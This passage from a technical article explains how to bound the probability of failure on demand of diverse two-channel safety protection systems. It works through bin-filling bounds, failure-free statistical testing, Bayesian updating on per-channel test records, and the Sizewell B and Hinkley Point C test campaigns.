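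Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, also give a shortcut for software whose pfd is small enough to fit entirely into the weakest class. The software then contributes at most its overall pfd times the highest y(i). In the invented pair, suppose channel B were hard-wired, with its overall pfd still 10⁻³. If its pfd were no more than 10⁻² in any class, the pair's pfd could not exceed 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁶, and the pair would meet its target wherever channel A's failures fell.

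### Why the hardware channel has to be simple

Bin-filling assumes that the two channels fail independently within each class. This assumption has a better basis than the similar one that the models of software diversity ruled out, because it holds as long as one channel has a constant pfd within the class. If the hardware-only channel has the same chance, y(i), of failing on every demand in class i, it makes no difference which of those demands the software fails on. The chance that both channels fail is then y(i) multiplied by the software-based channel's average pfd in the class.

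Two further conditions are necessary. The channels must be isolated effectively, so that a failure in one does not cause a failure in the other. If a shock or stress can affect both channels, the assessor must treat the demands that occur under it as a separate class with higher pfds. For instance, demands during a severe earthquake might form a class in which both channels are almost certain to fail.

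The method does not work if the hardware-only channel contains complex logic with design faults, even if the logic is hard-wired. A worn relay is about equally likely to fail on any demand that needs it. But a design fault, like a software fault, makes the channel fail only on particular demands, so the channel's pfd is no longer constant within the class, and the software may fail on exactly the same demands.

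Suppose, in the six-class example, that all the failures of the hardware-only channel came from design faults. It would fail on 466 demands in a million, and the 1,000 on which the software fails could include all of them. The pair's pfd would then be 4.66 × 10⁻⁴, which is 64 times the calculated bound of 7.32 × 10⁻⁶. A much smaller fault, affecting one demand in 100,000, would raise the hardware-only channel's pfd by only about 2%, but if the software failed on the same demands, the pair's pfd would be at least 10⁻⁵, which still exceeds the bound.

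Small variations in hardware pfd within a class are less serious. Bishop and colleagues noted in 2004 that the calculation remains conservative if the assessor uses a figure for each class that is at least as high as the pfd on any demand in it. This does not help with a design fault, because the channel's pfd is 1 on the affected demands, so the figure for the whole class would also have to be 1. For a channel whose logic might contain such faults, the 2014 paper recommends the more conservative approach in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*. But the upper bound for two software channels requires a figure for the software in each class, which the assessor does not have.

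In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini (2014) look for a way round this when both channels contain software. They consider pairs of programs developed separately by the same process. If at most a fraction θ of the programs that the process might produce fail on any one demand, the average pfd of a pair is at most θ times the average pfd of a single program. Of about 3,000 programs written for a simple mathematical problem, 23% failed on the hardest input and 10% on the easiest. With so small a ratio between the highest and lowest failure rates, the average pfd of a pair can be at most about 17% higher than it would be if the programs failed independently. Bishop and Strigini say, however, that nobody can yet derive credible values of this kind for a specific safety application. The result also applies to the average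 pair, not to two particular finished channels.

### What an assessor would have to collect

For two software channels, the assessor needs to know how often each class of demand occurs in real use, how many demands from each class each channel has handled, and how many it failed. Testing the channels separately is enough for the upper bound if the testers log the class of every demand and choose demands within each class with realistic frequencies. If the plant's pattern of use later changes but the mix of demands within each class stays the same, the assessor can put the new class frequencies into the formula without repeating the tests.

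For a software channel beside a hardware-only one, much of the information may already be in the plant's safety case. The assessor needs:

- the plant faults that create demands, with their frequencies and the equipment needed to respond to each
- the hardware pfd of both channels in each class, including classes for shared stresses
- one overall pfd for the software
- evidence that the channels are isolated from each other
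- evidence that the hardware-only channel's logic is simple enough to be free of design faults.

If there are too many classes to handle, the assessor can merge some and use the highest pfd among them.

The bound is more sensitive to errors in some of these inputs than in others. The frequencies of rare plant faults are hard to estimate, but errors in them have little effect because the software's overall pfd limits how much failure probability can be allocated among the classes. If class 1 in the example were a hundred times as common, the worst case would rise only from 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 9 × 10⁻⁶. An error in the hardware-only channel's pfd matters much more. If that pfd were twice as high as estimated in every class, the bound would double. The evidence about design faults is the hardest to express as a number, and a mistake in it could make the bound wrong by the full factor of 64.

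## Planning failure-free tests of the pair and of its channels

The bounds so far assume that each channel's pfd is known. For a finished program, the most direct evidence of a pfd is a long series of realistic test demands. Testers can also test the whole pair this way and bound its pfd without knowing the pfd of either channel. In both cases they normally plan for a run with no failures, because engineers who find a fault in a safety system correct it rather than measure how often it causes failures.

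### How many tests a claim needs

The reasoning that gave about 4,600 demands for a pfd of 10⁻³ works for any pfd. A system with a pfd of q handles N independently chosen demands without failure with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. For confidence 1 − α, the bound is the value of q at which this probability equals α, so

q = 1 − α^(1/N)

Since 1 − q is never greater than e⁻ᑫ, a simpler and slightly higher figure is also safe to use:

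upper bound on the pfd = ln(1/α) / N, with confidence 1 − α

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is 4.605. The table gives the number of successes each claim needs and how long one test rig would take at one minute per demand. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, reports tests of about that length on an alarm device for EDF.

| Claimed pfd, at 99% confidence | Demands without failure | Time at one minute each |
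|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,605 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,052 | 32 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,517 | 11 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,605,170 | 8.8 years |

The invented pair would need to pass 4.6 million tests in a row to support its target of 10⁻⁶. Passing 50,000 in a row would give a bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, only slightly better than the 10⁻⁴ that channel A already guarantees.

The pair also has to be much better than its target to be likely to pass. With a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁶, it would complete 4.6 million demands without failure only 1% of the time. If the channels failed independently, the pair's pfd would be 10⁻⁷, and it would still fail the test 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its pfd would have to be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

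### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 used similar arithmetic to argue that testing could not support the most demanding reliability requirements of the time. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed figures such as the 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour required of civil aircraft. In their analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for some number of hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for that long again without failing. Even odds on a billion more hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation, or about 114,000 years.

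An observer can claim higher reliability after testing only by starting with a stronger belief in it. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must essentially have believed in those odds before testing. They did not think that a developer's methods or past successes could usually justify so strong a belief. They also did not think that diversity would help, because someone would have to find out how often the versions fail together, and measuring that directly takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

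Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes the same point about diversity with an example in which each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The tester might take this as evidence of independence, although the test could not distinguish the two rates.

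Protection systems are easier to test than aircraft controls because they seldom have to act, and testers can simulate demands much faster than a plant produces them. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted that many systems would both receive inputs so rarely and be so quick to test. A reactor protection system partly fits this description, but a simulated plant fault can easily last a minute.

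Running many tests at once would shorten the campaign further. With 100 rigs, the 4.6 million tests for the invented pair would take about a month. Few projects could afford 100 copies of the real equipment, but simulated hardware would allow a very large number of tests in parallel. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* describes research by John May and Luping Chen on this approach. The assessor would then need evidence that the simulated hardware behaves like the real equipment.

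### Four conditions, and how each can fail

The formula holds only if the testers meet certain conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, take theirs from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Apart from a minimum of 100 tests, they come to this:

- the test demands have the same distribution as demands in real operation
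- the result of one test does not affect the result of another
- the testers detect every failure
- no failure occurs, and if one does, the count starts again from zero after the correction.

**Representative demands.** Suppose that 1% of real demands on a channel are of a rare kind, and that 50,000 tests include only 100 of these instead of the expected 500. All the channel's faults might affect only the rare demands, and 100 successes on those show only that the pfd within the class is below 4.6%. Since the class makes up 1% of real demands, the channel's overall pfd could be as high as 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, five times the formula's figure for 50,000 tests. In general, the bound rises by the same factor by which the tests under-represent the worst-covered class. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, provide a method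 for calculating the bound when the test and operating profiles differ.

Getting the frequencies right takes judgement and time. Kuball reports that when EDF tested protection relays for the motors that drive gas circulators, the testers gave four protective functions a weight of 0.25 each in every operating sequence. If one of these functions received half of all real demands, the bound could be twice as high as the formula gives. The claim was only a pfd below 10⁻², which takes about 460 tests at 99% confidence. Even so, specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more. The work, which also included non-statistical functional tests, cost £50,000 to £70,000.

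**Independent results.** A protection system normally resets after a reactor trip, so its software meets each demand from the same starting state. Tests can still influence one another if the reset is incomplete, or if something about the rig makes all of them easier than real demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but is not certain. In their model, a channel has a pfd of x, and a failure follows another failure with probability λ. The chance of n successes in a row is

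(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, a failure does not make the next one more likely, and the formula reduces to the usual (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every result matches the first, so the chance of n successes is 1 − x for any n. A channel with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would then pass a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

As successes accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rises to a peak and then, surprisingly, falls towards zero. A simplified example shows why. An assessor is 95% sure that a channel has a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and that its tests are independent. The assessor also sees a 4% chance that the pfd is 10⁻³ with independent tests, and a 1% chance that it is 10⁻³ with perfectly correlated tests.

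| Demands without failure | Probability that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | 97.2% |
| 500,000 | 39% |

The first 5,000 successes nearly eliminate the possibility of a bad channel with independent tests. Further successes make the good channel less probable, because a channel with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ should fail about five times in 500,000 demands, while a bad channel with perfectly correlated tests would almost certainly not fail at all. If the assessor had ruled out correlation and given the full 5% to a bad channel with independent tests, 5,000 successes would have raised the probability that the channel is good to 99.96%.

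Salako and Zhao found that only positive correlation has this effect. Allowing for negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, made no noticeable difference. The eventual collapse depends on an extreme possibility that the assessor has not excluded, and their early results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor also gives some probability to the channel having no faults. The effect still gives testers a reason to use part of a large budget to check the rig instead of running more tests, for instance by planting a known fault and confirming that the rig reports it.

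**Testers need a reliable way to judge each result.** If they overlook half of all failures at random, N failure-free tests provide only as much evidence as N/2 tests judged perfectly. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a test rig programmed with the wrong expected response to some demand will pass a faulty channel that gives that response every time. Judging a reactor protection system is relatively easy, since every simulated fault should lead to a trip. For a valve controller, which must regulate pressure continuously, EDF's testers compared the new device with a computer model and the controller it was replacing.

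Checking the two channels of a diverse pair against each other exposes every demand on which one channel acts and the other does not. It misses the coincident failures that make the pair fail, because when neither channel acts, the two outputs match and the rig records a success.

Failure-free testing starts again from zero after any correction, because the earlier tests were of a different program. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a correction is to run the new version for a long time. In an example from Kuball, a device that should raise an alarm when strain changes too quickly failed to do so for some changes just beyond the limit, because an undocumented feature rounded a time setting to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the settings to allow for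 this and ran a whole new set of tests, which found no failures.

Even restarting the test after each correction does not give full protection if the corrections are ineffective. A channel with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing a 4,605-demand test. If its engineers make up to ten attempts, and the corrections between them change nothing, the chance of passing at least once is nearly 10%. An assessor should therefore ask how many attempts came before the successful one.

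### Testing the channels separately

Testers may be unable to put the whole system on a test rig. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, at both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C the hardware for only one component was available for statistical testing. Their 2020 paper shows how to bound the pfd of a complete system from failure-free tests of its parts, without assuming that the parts fail independently.

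For a 1-out-of-2 pair, the argument takes only a few lines. Testers put nA randomly chosen demands to channel A and a separate sample of nB to channel B. The probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − pfdA)^nA × (1 − pfdB)^nB

The pair's pfd can be no higher than either channel's. Replacing both pfds in this formula with pfdAB can therefore only raise the result, so the probability of a clean test is at most

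(1 − pfdAB)^(nA + nB)

This is the probability that the pair would pass nA + nB tests as a complete system. The bound is therefore ln(1/α)/N, where N is the total number of tests, regardless of how the testers divide them.

The worst case occurs when the channels fail on exactly the same demands. A test of either channel can then reveal the shared fault, so a test of A is as useful as a test of B. A fault in only one channel would make a failure-free result less likely without raising the pair's pfd, so an assessor who wants the highest pfd consistent with that result can ignore such faults.

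Testing both channels on the same demands is less efficient. If the channels share all their faults, they both succeed or both fail on each demand, so the second result adds no information. The table compares three ways of using 9,210 channel tests.

| Test plan | Different demands tried | Bound on the pair's pfd at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4,605 demands to both channels | 4,605 | 10⁻³ |
| 4,605 demands to A and another 4,605 to B | 9,210 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
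| 9,210 demands to A and none to B | 9,210 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last plan includes no tests of channel B, and the bound is channel A's. Testing the channels separately does not justify any credit for diversity, and neither did the channels' pfds alone.

This reasoning also resolves an odd result from the discussion of confidence bounds, where 100 successful tests of channel A followed by 50 of the pair appeared to give less confidence in the pair than in A. Counting all 150 tests towards the pair gives 13.9% confidence that its pfd is below 10⁻³, compared with 9.5% for channel A.

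Testing the channels separately is of little use for the invented pair, however. If testers divided 4.6 million demands equally between the channels, they would expect about 230 failures of A and 2,300 of B, so they would have no failure-free run to put into the formula. For an even chance of seeing no failures, they could run at most about 6,900 tests, all on channel A, which would support a claim of only 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. Tests of the complete pair can run longer without failing because a failure of one channel alone does not make the pair fail. The method works best for confirming a modest claim about software that is probably much better than the claim requires. Once a channel has failed in a test, the assessor needs a method that can take the failure into account, such as Bayesian updating on records for each channel.

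### Why diversity can worsen the bound in a voted system

The result differs for systems that need more than one working channel. A 2-out-of-3 system has three channels and acts if at least two of them call for action, so it fails when any two fail together. If the three programs are different, the worst case is a fault shared by the two channels with the fewest tests. Tests of the third channel could not reveal that fault, so they do not count towards the bound.

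Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests and 95% confidence. If all three channels run the same program, they fail on the same demands, so every test counts and the bound is 10⁻³. With three different programs and 1,000 tests of each, only 2,000 count and the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻³. If two of the programs get 100 tests each and the third gets 2,800, only 200 count and the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻².

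The same rule covers other arrangements. If a system has m different channels and fails when any z of them fail together, dividing N tests equally among the channels gives a bound of (m/z) × ln(1/α)/N.

| System | Channel failures needed to defeat it | Bound relative to N tests of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2-out-of-4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 3-out-of-4 | 2 | 2.00 |

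The figures in the last column show what a failure-free test can prove, not how reliable the system is. The bound is lower for three copies of one program than for three different programs, even though voting cannot mask a fault in the copied program. Three different programs may well be more reliable, but an assessor who knows nothing about how their failures overlap has to allow for more ways of failing. Bishop and Povyakalo note that a limit on the proportion of shared failures would lower the bound for different programs, but they think such a limit would be difficult to justify without further research.

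When every part of a system has to work, the bound on the system's probability of failure depends only on the number of failure-free tests of its least-tested part. EDF's strain alarm needed one device to detect the change and another to announce it. No rig could run a large number of tests on the two together, so the testers ran about 3,000 on each. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 3,000 failure-free tests of each device would give a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the pair at 99% confidence, well below the target of 10⁻². For more complicated layouts, the best division of tests may leave some components untested. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming to find the best division.

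### The campaigns at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C

At Sizewell B, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the software-based primary system, slightly more than the 4,605 needed to support its required pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. The tests supported the claim for that system alone, so they gave no evidence about how often it would fail together with the hard-wired secondary system.

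The plan for Hinkley Point C is ten times as large. In 2011, EDF and the reactor's designer, AREVA, proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and said they would investigate running 50,000 on a simulator as a research project. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, replied that it still expected 50,000. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* also called for running them on the final version of the software, on a schedule that would let them begin once factory acceptance testing was complete. By 2017, according to the University of Bristol, EDF planned to run 50,000 tests on the final software release. If all succeed, they will support a pfd of 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence.

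The results do not appear to have been published yet. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2023) describes a May 2023 inspection of preparations for factory acceptance testing of the protection system's second version. ONR (2024) found the arrangements for functional testing of that version appropriate. According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026), the plant was still in installation and commissioning in June 2026, when inspectors gave a green rating after examining how the builders identify and track design changes. If such a change altered the protection software after the statistical tests, the count of failure-free tests would have to restart from zero.

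## Updating on test records that log each channel

When testers run both channels on the same demands, they learn more than whether the pair succeeded. If channel A fails on 20 demands and channel B handles all 20, the pair has no failures, but the record contains 20 direct observations of what B does when A fails. The formulas for failure-free tests don't use these observations.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, showed how to use such records with Bayes's theorem. Littlewood and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2002. Black-box inference means learning only from the pair's successes and failures. Clear-box inference means learning from each channel's as well. (The 2000 paper calls this "white-box".)

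### Four outcomes and three unknowns

Testers count how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs in n demands.

| Outcome | Count | Probability on one demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels fail | rAB | pfdAB |
| Only A fails | rA | pfdA − pfdAB |
| Only B fails | rB | pfdB − pfdAB |
| Neither fails | r0 | 1 − pfdA − pfdB + pfdAB |

The four probabilities add up to 1, so three unknowns determine them all: pfdA, pfdB and pfdAB. If the results of different demands are independent, the probability of a given set of counts is

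n! / (rAB! rA! rB! r0!) × pfdAB^rAB × (pfdA − pfdAB)^rA × (pfdB − pfdAB)^rB × (1 − pfdA − pfdB + pfdAB)^r0

Statisticians call this a multinomial likelihood. The factorials are the same whatever the pfds are, so they cancel out of the final result.

The assessor starts with a joint prior, which gives a probability to every combination of pfdA, pfdB and pfdAB. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the joint posterior. To get the posterior for pfdAB alone, the assessor adds up the joint posterior probabilities of all the combinations that contain each value of pfdAB. For continuous distributions, this sum is an integral over pfdA and pfdB.

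A black-box assessor first sums the prior over the other parameters to get a prior for pfdAB alone, then updates that prior with the simpler likelihood pfdAB^rAB × (1 − pfdAB)^(n − rAB).

An example with the invented pair shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the assessor knows that channel A's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and channel B's is 10⁻³, and thinks two values are equally likely for the pair's pfd. One is the target of 10⁻⁶, where B fails on 1% of the demands that A fails on. The other is 5 × 10⁻⁵, where B fails on half of them. Testers then run 10,000 demands and see no coincident failures.

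| Failures of A | Failures of B | Probability that the pair meets its target, black box | Same, clear box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 62% | 89% |
| 1 | 10 | 62% | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 62% | 38% |

The black-box figure is the same in every row because the pair never failed. The clear-box figure depends mostly on how often channel A failed. Each time A fails and B succeeds, the odds in favour of the target nearly double, because B succeeds on 99% of A's failures if the pair meets the target and only 50% if it doesn't. In the third row, A never failed, so the test didn't show how B behaves when A fails, and the probability stays at 50%. In the last row, a test with no failures at all lowers the probability that the pair meets the target. This seems wrong, and it happens because the channels' pfds are assumed to be known exactly.

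A black-box estimate is not a safe simplification because it can be too high or too low. Popov (2012), in *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, notes that nobody can know in advance which it will be, because that depends on both the prior and the observations.

### The 10,000-demand example

In their main numerical example, Littlewood and colleagues give channel A a pfd of 10⁻³ and channel B a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They treat both values as known, which might be nearly true of commercial products with very long operating records. The pair's pfd must then lie between 0 and 5 × 10⁻⁴, and they use a uniform prior over that range. The prior mean of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ implies that about half of B's failures coincide with failures of A. Littlewood and colleagues call this quite pessimistic and do not claim it is plausible.

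In 10,000 demands, A is expected to fail 10 times and B 5 times. The table shows results for exactly these numbers of failures, varying how many coincide. All values of the pair's pfd are in units of 10⁻⁴. Before the test, the median is 2.5, and the pfd has a 95% probability of being below 4.75 (the 95th percentile).

| Coincident failures | Median, black box | Median, clear box | 95th percentile, black box | 95th percentile, clear box |
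|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.86 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 3.96 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 4.65 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 4.40 | 4.80 | 4.85 |

With no coincident failures, using the channel records reduces the 95th percentile from 2.86 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. In the last row, A failed on every demand that B failed on. The black-box estimate is too optimistic in this case because it does not include this information.

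The result also depends on how often the channels fail. If A had failed only 5 times and B twice, with no coincident failures, the clear-box 95th percentile would be about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, worse than the black-box figure. A stronger prior reduces the effect of any record. Littlewood and colleagues repeated the calculation with a prior of the same mean but concentrated around the middle of the range. With no coincident failures, its 95th percentile fell only from 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.06 × 10⁻⁴ (black box) or 2.69 × 10⁻⁴ (clear box).

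For the invented pair, the same method gains almost nothing. In a million demands, A would fail about 100 times and B about 1,000 times. If none of these failures coincided, and the prior for the pair was uniform from 0 to 10⁻⁴, the 95th percentile would be 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the black box and 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the clear box. If B succeeds on all 100 demands that A fails, we can say with 95% confidence that B fails on no more than about 3% of such demands. Since A fails about once in 10,000 demands, this puts the pair's pfd below 3 × 10⁻⁶. A million demands without a coincident failure support the same bound without the separate channel records.

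The target requires B to succeed on at least 99% of the demands that A fails on. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 459 failures of A, and A needs about 4.6 million demands to fail that many times. A black-box test of the pair would need the same number of demands. Logging the channels can therefore shorten the test substantially only if the assessor also has reason to think that heavy overlap between their failures is unlikely.

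There is also a practical obstacle, because the count restarts whenever engineers correct a channel. Long records with many channel failures are therefore more likely for products that the plant's engineers cannot change.

### Does the record show negative correlation?

Littlewood and colleagues interpret the first row of the table as a sign of negative correlation, meaning that the channels fail together less often than independent channels would. They say that with 10 failures of A and 5 of B, independence would lead us to expect 2.5 coincident failures. This figure is wrong. If the failures are independent, each of B's 5 failures has a chance of 10 in 10,000 of falling on a demand that A also failed on. The expected number is therefore

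10 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.005

The figure of 2.5 is what the prior predicts, since 10,000 demands multiplied by the prior mean of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ is 2.5.

The absence of coincident failures is evidence against the heavy overlap that the prior assumed. It is not evidence of negative correlation, because independent channels with these numbers of failures would show no coincident failures 99.5% of the time. If the channels were independent, the pair's pfd would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the chance of seeing no coincident failures would fall to 5% only after about 6 million demands.

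The percentiles in the table neither depend on nor support the mistaken remark. The uniform prior gives a 99.9% probability that the pair is worse than independent, and the clear-box posterior still gives 99.4% after 10,000 demands with no coincident failures. An assessor who accepted the paper's interpretation might wrongly claim that the channels had been shown to do better than independence.

A second example in the paper contains a similar slip. In 4,000 demands, both channels fail together once, A fails alone 24 times and B fails alone 20 times. Littlewood and colleagues give the expected number of coincident failures under independence as 1.4, and again infer negative correlation. The correct figure is about 0.13, so one coincident failure is more than independence predicts. The clear-box estimate is still better than the black-box one because, under the prior, about half of the better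 channel's failures would be shared.

### Why a test with no failures can make the pair look worse

The odd result in the last row of the invented pair's table also occurs in the 10,000-demand example, where the best possible test result, no failures in either channel, reduces confidence in the pair. The published 95th percentile rises from 4.75 × 10⁻⁴ before the test to 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ after it. Direct integration gives 4.95 × 10⁻⁴, and Littlewood and colleagues caution that these calculations are vulnerable to numerical error.

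A two-by-two table of the outcomes explains why.

| | A fails | A succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fails | pfdAB | pfdB − pfdAB | pfdB |
| B succeeds | pfdA − pfdAB | 1 − pfdA − pfdB + pfdAB | 1 − pfdB |
| Total | pfdA | 1 − pfdA | 1 |

If the assessor knows pfdA and pfdB exactly, the totals are fixed and pfdAB is the only unknown. Increasing it reduces the probability that one channel fails alone, and increases the probability that both succeed by the same amount. The chance of n demands with no failures of any kind is

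(1 − pfdA − pfdB + pfdAB)ⁿ

which is greatest when pfdAB is greatest. A test with no failures therefore moves the posterior towards higher values of pfdAB, however long the test is and whatever the prior for pfdAB, as long as it allows more than one value.

In the example, the two channels should produce a total of about 15 failures in 10,000 demands. If the channels never fail together, these failures fall on about 15 different demands. If B fails only when A does, they fall on about 10, so a test with no failures is more likely. The chance of such a test is about 3 in 10 million in the first case and 450 in 10 million in the second, or about 148 times as high.

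Both chances are tiny. An engineer who saw no failures in 10,000 demands would conclude that the channels were better than their stated pfds. An assessor who has treated those pfds as certain cannot conclude this, and can explain the result only by overlap between the channels' failures.

A small doubt about the pfds can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the assessor assigns a 1% probability to both channels having pfds ten times lower than stated, with the pair's pfd again uniform over its possible range. After 10,000 demands with no failures, that probability rises from 1% to 99.7%, and the pair's mean pfd falls from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. Without the 1% doubt, the mean would have risen to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴.

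Littlewood and colleagues conclude that assuming known pfds is useful only if the test is long enough to produce some channel failures. Treating the pfds as uncertain does not always solve this problem. In their 4,000-demand example, which uses uncertain pfds, the assessor still expects about 27 failures of A and 20 of B under the prior. If neither channel fails, the median for the pair rises from 2.25 × 10⁻³ to about 3.5 × 10⁻³. The prior has to give a reasonable probability to channels good enough to pass the test.

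### Choosing a joint prior

Statisticians often choose a prior from a family that will also contain the posterior, because this makes the calculation easy. For four outcomes, the Dirichlet family has this property. A Dirichlet prior has one positive number for each outcome, which acts like a count from an imaginary earlier test. Updating means adding the actual test counts to these numbers.

This convenience removes the benefit of logging the channels. Let αAB be the prior's number for coincident failures and α the sum of all four numbers. The pair's mean pfd after the test is

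(αAB + rAB) / (α + n)

The counts of single-channel failures, rA and rB, do not affect the posterior mean or any other part of the pair's posterior, which is the same one that black-box inference gives. For example, an assessor whose prior is equivalent to one coincident failure in 10,000 demands starts with a mean of 10⁻⁴. After 10,000 demands with no coincident failures, the mean is 5 × 10⁻⁵, whether A failed alone 1,000 times or never. Few engineers would think those two records equally good evidence about the pair, but an assessor who picks a Dirichlet prior only for convenience treats them as if they were, perhaps without noticing.

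A more natural approach is to state beliefs about each channel first, then about their overlap. In one of Popov's examples, each channel's pfd has its own distribution between 0 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.005. Given the two channel pfds, the probability that both channels fail on the same demand has a distribution between 0 and the smaller pfd, centred on half that pfd.

The example assumes that the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent, so learning A's pfd would not change the assessor's opinion of B. This is different from assuming that the channels fail independently. Popov points out that testing can correct the first assumption if it is wrong, because the joint posterior can include a dependence that was missing from the prior. If the assessor assumes independent failures, no amount of contrary evidence can correct that assumption. Independent beliefs are still hard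 to justify if the channels share a supplier.

The number of beliefs an assessor must specify grows quickly with the size of the system. A pair of channels connected through an interface to one other component has 16 possible outcomes and 15 unknowns. Popov thinks it is far from obvious whether an assessor does better with a complete model and a poor prior or with a simpler model and a prior that reflects real beliefs.

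Littlewood and colleagues tried a shortcut for the two-channel case. The assessor states only an upper limit for each channel's pfd and a prior for the pair's pfd, and the calculation treats each channel's pfd as equal to its limit. Real channels will usually fail less often than those limits imply, and this raises the estimate of the pair's pfd, as it did when A failed 5 times and B twice.

In the 4,000-demand example with one coincident failure, the shortcut gave a 95th percentile of 2.75 × 10⁻³, compared with 0.76 × 10⁻³ for the full prior. The shortcut was more pessimistic in all the typical cases that Littlewood and colleagues tried. They had not found general conditions that guarantee this, and they warn that it may not hold for results that are practically impossible under the prior. The shortcut is also little use when neither channel fails, the result testers of safety systems hope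 for. In that case its 95th percentile rose from 4.85 × 10⁻³ before the test to 7.25 × 10⁻³ after it. Later methods require only one or two beliefs from the assessor and find the worst prior consistent with them.

Another way to choose between models is to compare their predictions with later results. Popov simulated systems made up of a redundant pair and one other component, with known failure probabilities, and scored each model by the probability it had assigned to what happened next. A model that used the channel records did best in most of the examples, though in one the black-box model became more accurate as testing continued. This kind of comparison requires observed failures. The simulated systems failed about once in 1,000 demands or more often, but a protection system good enough to enter service might not fail at all during the test.

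### Testing a hypothesis about coincident failure

Kristiansen (2011), in *A component-based approach for assessing reliability of compound software*, addresses the narrower question of whether the probability of coincident failure is below a limit fixed in advance. The assessor treats the two components' pfds as known and uses them to bound this probability. It can be no higher than the smaller pfd and, because Kristiansen assumes that the failures are positively correlated, no lower than the product of the two. The assessor then states a prior over this range, and testers continue until the probability that the pair is below the limit reaches a required level, such as 99%.

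The update uses only the number of coincident failures, so this is a black-box method with a prior based on knowledge of the channels. Ignoring failures of one channel alone avoids the no-failure paradox, but it also discards any evidence those failures could have provided.

Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone, in *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*, apply the method to a phone service that helps people with dementia find their way home. One component locates the phone by GPS and has a pfd of 10⁻², and another uses the mobile network and Wi-Fi and has a pfd of 10⁻³. The probability that both components fail together must therefore be between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and the service requires it to be below about 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. Kristiansen and colleagues calculate how many failure-free tests would show with 99% confidence that this requirement is met.

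| Method | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| Classical confidence bound | 46,557 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior over the possible range | 51,793 |
| Bayesian, prior concentrated at the low end | 951 |

The uniform prior needs more tests than the classical method because it rules out values below 10⁻⁵, the values that a failure-free test would support most strongly. The figure of 951 does not follow from the published formula. Under that formula, the third prior already gives a 99.8% probability that the pair is below the limit, so no tests would be needed. Anyone judging such a claim needs to know the probability before testing as well as the number of tests.

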